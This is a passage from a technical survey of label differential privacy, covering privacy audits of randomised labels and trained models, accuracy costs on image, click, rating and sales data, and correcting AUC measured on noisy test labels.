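Privacy audits try to separate leakage of people's own labels from guesses based on their features. Busa-Fekete and colleagues do so by comparing two attackers who both know how labels depend on features and make the best possible guesses. The uninformed attacker sees only the features, while the informed attacker also sees what the privacy mechanism releases, such as randomised labels or the share of buyers in a group.

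For real data, the auditor uses the predictions of a classifier trained on the true labels in place of that knowledge. The auditor then calculates how much each person's odds change and looks at the distribution of changes as well as the average, because a mechanism can protect most people's labels and still reveal a few completely.

For randomised response, the audit does not independently estimate ε. The auditor calculates the change in log odds from the flip probability in the specification, so the change equals the stated ε for every person. This calculation would not reveal a programming error that made the shop flip labels half as often as intended. The method is useful for comparing mechanisms on the same data, including those without an ε.

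It also requires the probability of each possible output given each label, which is easy to calculate for randomised response or group totals but not for a trained neural network. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adds that the average gain would be hard to convert into an estimate of ε because each person starts from a different baseline.

### Auditing a model without changing its training data

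The random yes-no labels that Malek and colleagues planted in the training data give everyone the same baseline, but they require changes to the training pipeline, and too many of them make the model worse. Kalemaj and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed an audit that leaves the training data alone:

1. The company trains its model as usual.
2. For each person in the audit, the auditor tosses a coin. On heads, the attacker sees the person's real training label. On tails, the attacker sees a proxy label, drawn at random from the predictions of a separate reference model.
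3. The attacker, who also has the features and the trained model, guesses whether the label is real or a proxy. It can decline to guess about people when it is unsure.
4. The auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

If the reference model is good, real and proxy labels look alike to anyone without the trained model, and the attacker can only guess at random. The attacker can do better if the trained model has memorised real labels. Suppose the attacker sees the label "bought" for Ann. The reference model gave her a 10% chance of buying, but the trained model gives her 40%. The increase suggests that "bought" is Ann's real label and that the trained model learned it from her record. To score Ann, the attacker multiplies the difference, 0.3, by the square of the probability the reference model gave to any other label, 0.9², which gives about 0.24. The attacker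 then guesses about the people with the largest positive or negative scores.

With δ = 0, label DP limits the probability that a guess is right to e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 60% of a very large number of guesses are right, ε must therefore be at least ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Kalemaj and colleagues use a version of this calculation that also accounts for δ and for chance, with 95% confidence.

The Criteo audit used one day's clicks to train the reference model and the next day's to train the audited model, and ran the game on 200,000 people. A company that updates its model regularly could use an earlier version as the reference instead of training another. The table gives the average estimate of ε for LP-MST, the staged method that learns its own prior, with one and two stages, and for a version of teacher voting (PATE).

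| Method | No protection | Stated ε = 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Two stages | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PATE | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

All the estimates for private models are below the stated ε, so the audit found no violation. But the estimates for unprotected models are only about 1.5, so an estimate of 1.3 for a model with a stated ε of 8 is no evidence that it is much safer than an unprotected one. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with estimates of 2.1 to 2.5 without protection, 1.9 to 2.2 at a stated ε of 10, and 0.4 to 0.9 at a stated ε of 1.

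Kalemaj and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the attacker seeing only the finished model and not the gradients. The stated ε is also a worst case that a real dataset may never reach. They found similar values with conventional audits, which test whether a model reveals who was in its training data, so the gap is not specific to their method.

The estimates came much closer to the stated ε when the attacker saw the randomised labels themselves. In simulations with a million records, the audit of randomised response was tight for ε between 1 and 4 if the attacker guessed about 0.1% of people. Below that range, it overestimated the privacy loss because there were too few guesses. Guessing about 1% of people corrected this but loosened the estimates at higher ε. A platform in split learning can often work out the randomised labels from the gradients, so these simulations are a better guide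 to what it could learn than the low figures for finished models.

The audit depends on the quality of the proxy labels. If the reference model's predictions differ systematically from the real labels, the attacker can identify the proxies without using the audited model, and the auditor overestimates the leak. The theory allows for such a difference through a parameter τ, the largest gap between the real and proxy label probabilities. In the simulations, however, even a τ of 0.01 pushed the estimate close to zero. Kalemaj and colleagues therefore recommend setting τ to zero when the reference model is the best available, which is reasonable only if no attacker can build a better one.

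### The missing audit of a two-party transcript

Neither audit covers the messages that two parties exchange during training. Busa-Fekete and colleagues examine released labels and group totals, and Kalemaj and colleagues examine finished models and simulated randomised labels. No published audit appears to estimate ε from a complete two-party transcript. Yang and colleagues came closest when they compared the measured and predicted success of their shortest-distance attack, but they tested single messages and did not combine what the platform receives over several passes.

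Such an audit would be fairly easy to run. The shop could replace the labels of 10,000 training records with labels chosen by coin toss, then train with its usual protection. The auditor would take the platform's position, keep every gradient, and try to guess the planted labels. If the shop randomises each label once at ε = 1, the best attack guesses correctly about 73.1% of the time, which would show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 0.96.

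If a software error made the shop draw fresh noise in each pass, as in the earlier example with 21 passes, it would be easy to see because the attacker's success rate would correspond to an ε of about 4.5. An audit of the finished model could easily miss the error, since even unprotected models scored only about 1.5 on Criteo.

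## The cost in accuracy

Training on randomised labels can barely reduce accuracy or make a model useless, depending on the task and on ε. The table gives examples from six papers. "One machine" means the researchers trained an undivided model. "Split" means they divided the network as two parties would, but used public data rather than two companies' records.

| Source | Task and measure | Method | Set-up | ε | Private | Unprotected |
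|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghazi and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Randomised response | One machine | 1 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| Ghazi and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-100, accuracy | Randomised response | One machine | 3 | 21.0% | 76.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | Avazu clicks, AUC | Laplace noise (TPSL) | Split | 1 | 0.742 | 0.752 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Criteo clicks, log loss (lower is better) | Randomised response | One machine | 1 | 0.360 | 0.123 |
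| Zmushko and colleagues, 2024 | Film reviews, accuracy | PSLF | Split | 0.1 | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| Liu and Ding, 2026 | Unbalanced CIFAR-10, accuracy | Randomised response | One machine | 1 | 53.7% | 92.3% |
| Liu and Huang, 2026 | Sale amounts, typical error | RPWithPrior | One machine | 1 | €76 | €56 |

Most of the one-machine figures should also hold for split learning. If the shop randomises its labels before training, the two parties make the same updates as one machine would with the same layers, batches and noisy labels. PATE-FM is an exception, because its teachers need true labels and features in one place.

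### Images

Ghazi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show how quickly accuracy drops as ε falls. "One stage" means plain randomised response, and "two stages" means LP-MST. The last row gives the best results then published for full differential privacy, which protects the images as well as the labels. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Data and method | ε = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Unprotected |
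|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one stage | 60.0 | 82.4 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10, two stages | 63.7 | 86.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.5 | – |
| CIFAR-100, one stage | – | – | 21.0 | 46.3 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100, two stages | – | – | 28.7 | 50.2 | 74.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, full privacy | – | 67 | 69.3 | 70 | 73 | – |

On CIFAR-10, label differential privacy lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points at ε = 8 and by 35 at ε = 1. Even at ε = 1, the model is far more accurate than its training labels, only 23% of which are correct. The false labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each of which gets about 8.5% of all labels, so the true class is still the most common label among similar images.

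A larger number of classes lowers accuracy in two ways. At ε = 3, randomised response keeps 69% of labels with ten classes and 17% with a hundred. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the model learns each class from about 84 correct labels instead of 3,450.

The second stage improves accuracy most when the noise is greatest. It adds nearly eight points on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3 and nothing on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. A third stage added another one or two points in the cases that Ghazi and colleagues tried.

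The gap of about 20 points between label privacy and full privacy overstates how much protecting the images lowers accuracy. The usual method for full privacy limits the length of each example's gradient separately, which was hard to do for large networks, so researchers used smaller networks. One of the models in the last row reached only 80% accuracy even without privacy.

### The value of a good prior

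Wu and colleagues reran several methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the handwritten digits, at two values of ε:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 61.5% | 15.5% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| ALIBI | 67.5% | 13.6% | 96.3% | 21.5% |
| PATE-FM | 92.4% | 18.6% | 99.3% | 23.6% |
| RRWithPrior, prior from the same dataset | 75.4% | 66.3% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
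| RRWithPrior, prior from other data | 89.5% | 87.6% | 94.6% | 86.2% |

When ε drops from 1 to 0.1, accuracy falls by at least 46 points without a prior and by at most about nine points with one. PATE-FM is the best method at ε = 1 but is close to useless at ε = 0.1.

A prior helps this much when the features already sort people into the right groups. With Ghazi and colleagues' image clusters, for example, the private labels were needed for little more than naming each cluster, which noisy counts can do even when ε is very small. Browsing records separate buyers from non-buyers much less cleanly than photographs separate ships from frogs, so a shop can't expect the same benefit.

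An imperfect prior reduces accuracy when ε is large. At ε = 8, Ghazi and colleagues' cluster priors produced less accurate models than using no prior, because plain randomised response already keeps nearly every label and the prior only rules out some true ones.

### Unbalanced classes

Liu and Ding tested BlockRR on CIFAR-10 after removing images so that six classes had 4,500 to 5,000 training images each and four had 1,000 to 1,500. They report overall accuracy and the average of the ten per-class accuracies, which gives rare and common classes equal weight.

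| ε | Overall: plain | Overall: RRWithPrior | Overall: BlockRR | Per class: plain | Per class: RRWithPrior | Per class: BlockRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 29.1% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 53.7% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 46.0% | 38.4% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 73.2% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 70.9% | 86.1% |
| Unprotected | 92.3% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

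The figures don't support Liu and Ding's view that BlockRR has a clear advantage at low ε, at least over plain randomised response. BlockRR's lead in overall accuracy is never more than 1.5 points, and results for the same method varied by about two points between runs. Plain randomised response has the better per-class average at every ε up to 3.

The comparison on a second, more unbalanced version of the data also favours BlockRR unfairly. Liu and Ding tried seven values of the setting l on the test images and, for each ε from 0.6 to 4, reported only BlockRR's best result. At ε = 3 and 4 the best value was l = 0, which turns BlockRR into plain randomised response.

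RRWithPrior clearly did worse than plain randomised response. At ε = 2, its per-class accuracy was 26 points lower, because a single prior for everyone removes the rare classes from the noisy labels.

### Clicks

Label privacy seems to reduce accuracy much more on advertising data. Wu and colleagues trained decision trees on 800,000 records from Criteo, about 3% of them clicks, and measured log loss, the average cross-entropy on test records. Predicting a 3% chance of a click for every record gives a log loss of 0.135. The best model without label privacy scored 0.123, so the features lowered the loss by only 0.012 even without that protection.

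At ε = 2 and below, none of the private methods tested beat a constant prediction, which gives everyone the average noisy click rate. The last column of the table shows the log loss of this constant prediction, which is calculated rather than measured.

| ε | Randomised response | With noise correction | PATE | Noisy average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
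| 4 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.151 | 0.194 | 0.207 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.177 | 0.248 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.676 | 0.650 |

At ε = 2 and below, the results for randomised response match the last column to within 0.003. Flipping raises the apparent click rate from 3% to 14% at ε = 2 and to 28% at ε = 1, so the model's predictions are far too high, which increases log loss. Nearly all of the increase comes from this bias, and the shop knows the flip probability that causes it.

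The corrected version still scored worse than the constant prediction, but the choice of ε didn't make that unavoidable. From 800,000 corrected labels, the shop can estimate the overall click rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points at ε = 2 and 1.1 points at ε = 0.1. If it predicted that estimate for everyone, it would typically score about 0.135 at ε = 2 and 0.137 at ε = 0.1. The much worse score of 0.646 at ε = 0.1 must therefore come from the training method, possibly because the trees fitted the noise.

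This also explains why AUC fell by only 0.01 on Avazu at ε = 1 in Yang and colleagues' experiments, since bias does not change the order of the predictions.

In 2026, Kalemaj and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' set-up for their audits. RRWithPrior with one prior for everyone again produced no meaningful model at ε = 2 and below. Their audits of plain randomised response also suggest that the settings that lose little accuracy give a finished model little measurable protection. At ε = 8, where the log loss is the same as without privacy, the audited ε was also almost the same as without privacy. It fell clearly only at a stated ε of 2 and below, where the uncorrected model is worse than a constant prediction.

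### Why rare labels suffer most

Suppose the shop wants to know the purchase rate r in a group of similar users. With true labels, the variance per record is r(1 − r). Randomised response with the bias correction adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², whatever r is. To reach the same precision as with true labels, the shop therefore needs more records by a factor of

1 + e^ε / ((e^ε − 1)² r(1 − r)).

| ε | r = 50% | r = 25% | r = 3% | r = 0.6% |
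|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 401 | 534 | 3,435 | 16,754 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 33 | 155 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 31 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The last column uses the purchase rate in Alibaba's data. At ε = 1, a shop with that rate would need 155 times as many records, while a shop where half of the users buy would need fewer than five times as many.

Clicks and purchases are also hard to predict from features. Every picture of a ship has the label "ship", so the noise averages out over similar pictures and leaves the correct label clear. By contrast, two groups of users may differ only slightly, with 2% of one clicking and 4% of the other. To measure that difference with a standard error of one percentage point, the shop needs 580 true labels from each group, or 19,000 noisy labels from each at ε = 1.

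Large advertisers may have enough data to tolerate this loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues sampled a million records from a dataset of more than four billion, so their result is better evidence about ε = 2 with 800,000 training records than about ε = 2 in general.

### Ratings and sale amounts

Label privacy reduced accuracy only slightly on MovieLens, a public set of a million film ratings. Ghazi and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.868 stars without privacy. At ε = 3, the error was 0.902 with one training stage and 0.891 with two. Randomised response leaves 83% of the ratings unchanged at this ε because there are only five possible values.

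However, the guarantee covers only a single rating, and the 6,040 users gave an average of 166 ratings each. Across all of a typical user's ratings, the total ε is about 500, which provides no meaningful protection. Protecting all of a user's ratings with a total ε of 3 would leave about 0.02 for each rating, making the noisy ratings almost random.

Liu and Huang compared methods for numerical labels on 1.6 million Criteo sales of up to €400. They report mean squared errors. The table gives the square roots, in euros:

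| ε | Laplace noise | Randomised response on bins | Unbiased randomiser | RPWithPrior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 687 | 106 | 89 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 157 | 104 | 69 | 79 |
| 1 | 94 | 99 | 68 | 76 |
| 2 | 69 | 85 | 67 | 66 |
| 4 | 60 | 69 | 65 | 57 |
| 8 | 56 | 66 | 54 | 56 |
| Unprotected | 56 | 66 | 53 | 56 |

RPWithPrior, Liu and Huang's own method, had the lowest error at ε ≤ 0.1 and at ε = 2, 4 and 6. Laplace noise was slightly better at 3, and the unbiased randomiser from the 2023 paper on regression was best from 0.3 to 1.5 and at 8. At ε = 0.1, Laplace noise did worse than always guessing €200, which is never wrong by more than €200.

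Randomised response on bins performed poorly partly for reasons unrelated to privacy. Even without noise, its error was €66, compared with €56 for RPWithPrior. Liu and Huang also give no score for a constant prediction, the baseline that was so informative for clicks.

Their data preparation would not be private in split learning either. They started with 16 million clicks and removed every click without a sale and every sale above €400. A platform that saw which clicks remained would know who had bought.

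### Records, parameters and ε

Theory gives a rough idea of how these costs scale. For convex losses and ε below 1, Ghazi and colleagues' bound on the extra error with label DP is proportional to K/(ε√n) for K classes and n records. The best possible bound for full differential privacy is proportional to

1/√n + √p / (εn),

where p is the number of parameters in the model. Both are multiplied by the same two constants, which describe the size of the parameter space and the steepness of the loss.

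The label bound does not depend on the number of parameters, p, which is an advantage for large models. With two classes, a million records and ε = 0.5, it is 0.004. The bound for full privacy is 0.0073 with ten million parameters.

With a thousand parameters, though, the bound for full privacy is 0.0011, about a quarter of the label bound, even though full privacy protects more. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are equal at (K − ε)²n parameters, or 2.25 million here. Full privacy can be more accurate on small models because a trusted trainer adds noise to totals over many people, while randomised response adds it to every label. In ordinary split learning a trainer cannot do this, because the platform needs a separate gradient for each person.

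The formulas are upper bounds for convex problems, so they can't predict the accuracy of a neural network. But in both the formulas and the experiments, more records improve accuracy, and more classes or a smaller ε reduce it.

### Language models

A language model that learns to predict the next token has one class for every token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, randomised response at ε = 8 reports the true one with probability

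e^8 / (e^8 + 49,999) = 2,981 / 52,980 ≈ 5.6%.

The other 94% of the labels are random tokens, and nearly all of them make no sense in context. The shop would need ε = 10.8 to keep half of the labels. Each token is a separate label, so a message of 100 tokens at ε = 8 per token has a total ε of 800.

A prior could narrow the choice to a few plausible tokens, but it would exclude unlikely ones, such as names and numbers, which are often the private part of a text. A language model, the obvious prior, would also invalidate the privacy argument because it predicts each token from the true tokens before it. Those tokens are labels too, so changing one label alters the noise on later ones.

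Label DP is a poor fit for next-token prediction because it treats the features as public, and in this task the labels are the same text as the features, shifted by one token.

Label differential privacy suits tasks with one label per text, such as classifying a review as positive or negative. These tasks also have few classes, but in the split fine-tuning tests by Zmushko and colleagues, PSLF at ε = 0.1 was still little better than sending no gradients.

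### Measuring accuracy with noisy labels

Test labels are private too. If someone publishes an exact ROC curve, an attacker who knows all the test labels but one can try both values for the last and see which reproduces the curve. Advertisers evaluating a shared model may therefore randomise their test labels, which distorts the measured AUC. In *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning*, which simulated advertisers using Criteo data, a model with a true AUC of 0.770 scored 0.600 on labels randomised at ε = 1.

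To see why, take a random pair of records, one reported as positive and one as negative. Let α be the share of reported positives that are really negative, and β the share of reported negatives that are really positive.

- With probability (1 − α)(1 − β), both reports are right, and the model ranks the pair correctly with probability AUC.
- With probability αβ, both are wrong, and the chance becomes 1 − AUC.
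- Otherwise both records really belong to the same class, and the chance is ½.

Adding these up and solving for the true value gives

AUC = (noisy AUC − (α + β)/2) / (1 − α − β).

In the Criteo test set, 25.6% of the records are positive, and at ε = 1 the flip probability is 26.9%. The reported positives then consist of 18.7% of all records that are truly positive and 20.0% that are not, so α = 20.0/38.7 = 0.517. The reported negatives contain 6.9% that are truly positive and 54.4% that are not, so β = 6.9/61.3 = 0.112. The corrected value is

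(0.600 − 0.3145) / 0.371 = 0.770.

The evaluator can estimate the true share of positives from the noisy reports. If 38.7% of the records have a positive report and each label is flipped with probability 0.269, the estimated share is (0.387 − 0.269)/(1 − 2 × 0.269), or 25.5%.

Flipping labels multiplies the AUC's distance from ½ by 1 − α − β. This factor is 0.37 with the 25.6% positives here. With 3% positives it would be 0.07, the same model's measured AUC would be 0.518, and correcting it would multiply any random error by 15. With 25.6% positives and 458,000 test records, the corrected AUC has a standard deviation of 0.002 at ε = 1 and 0.026 at ε = 0.1. Ten times as many records would cut these standard deviations to roughly a third.

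The formula assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the true label. It would not work for RRWithPrior with a separate prior for each person, because the flips would then depend on the features, as the model's ranking does.

*Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* also tests a central alternative to flipping labels. Each advertiser uses its true labels to compute the number of positives and the sum of their ranks, then adds noise to both totals. With ten advertisers and ε = 1, the best version had a standard deviation of 0.00005, about 40 times smaller than with flipped labels. Flipping was more accurate when each advertiser had only ten records.

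A single shop in split learning can compute the exact AUC because it holds the predictions and the true labels. It needs to add noise only if it shares the result with the platform.

### Comparison with defences that have no ε

Many defences for vertical federated learning have no privacy budget. KDk softens the labels with a teacher model's predictions, LabObf maps each label to several numerical codes, and LADSG replaces gradients with similar ones. Their designers judge them by how much they weaken particular attacks and how little they reduce accuracy.

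Differentially private methods are often less accurate than other defences with a similar leak score. On film reviews, P³EFT's accuracy was more than 11 points higher than that of PSLF at ε = 0.1, with a similar leak score. But two defences that limit an attack to the same accuracy may offer very different protection.

Suppose half of 10,000 customers bought something and the features don't help predict which ones. One shop uses randomised response at ε = 0.41, which keeps 60% of the labels and flips the rest. Another shop uses a defence that hides 8,000 labels and exposes the other 2,000. An attacker guesses 60% of the labels correctly in both cases, but randomised response changes the attacker's odds on any customer's label by at most a factor of 1.5, while the other defence leaves 2,000 customers with no protection.

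The result also depends on which attack the researchers try, as the different scores against Laplace noise on Criteo showed. If a method has an ε, its guarantee also holds against untested attacks, but if it has none, a low score is evidence only about the attacks tested.

Softened and coded labels can fail in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. If a scheme spreads each label over three of ten classes and always includes the true one, anyone who sees the result can rule out the other seven, so no finite ε applies. If each code belongs to only one class, an attacker who works out the code book can read every label.

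Attack accuracy can also overstate the leak, because it includes labels that can be guessed from the features alone, as with PSLF's high leak scores on film reviews. Planting random labels in the training data would allow both kinds of defence to be measured on the same scale, though for a defence without an ε this would give only a lower limit on the leak.
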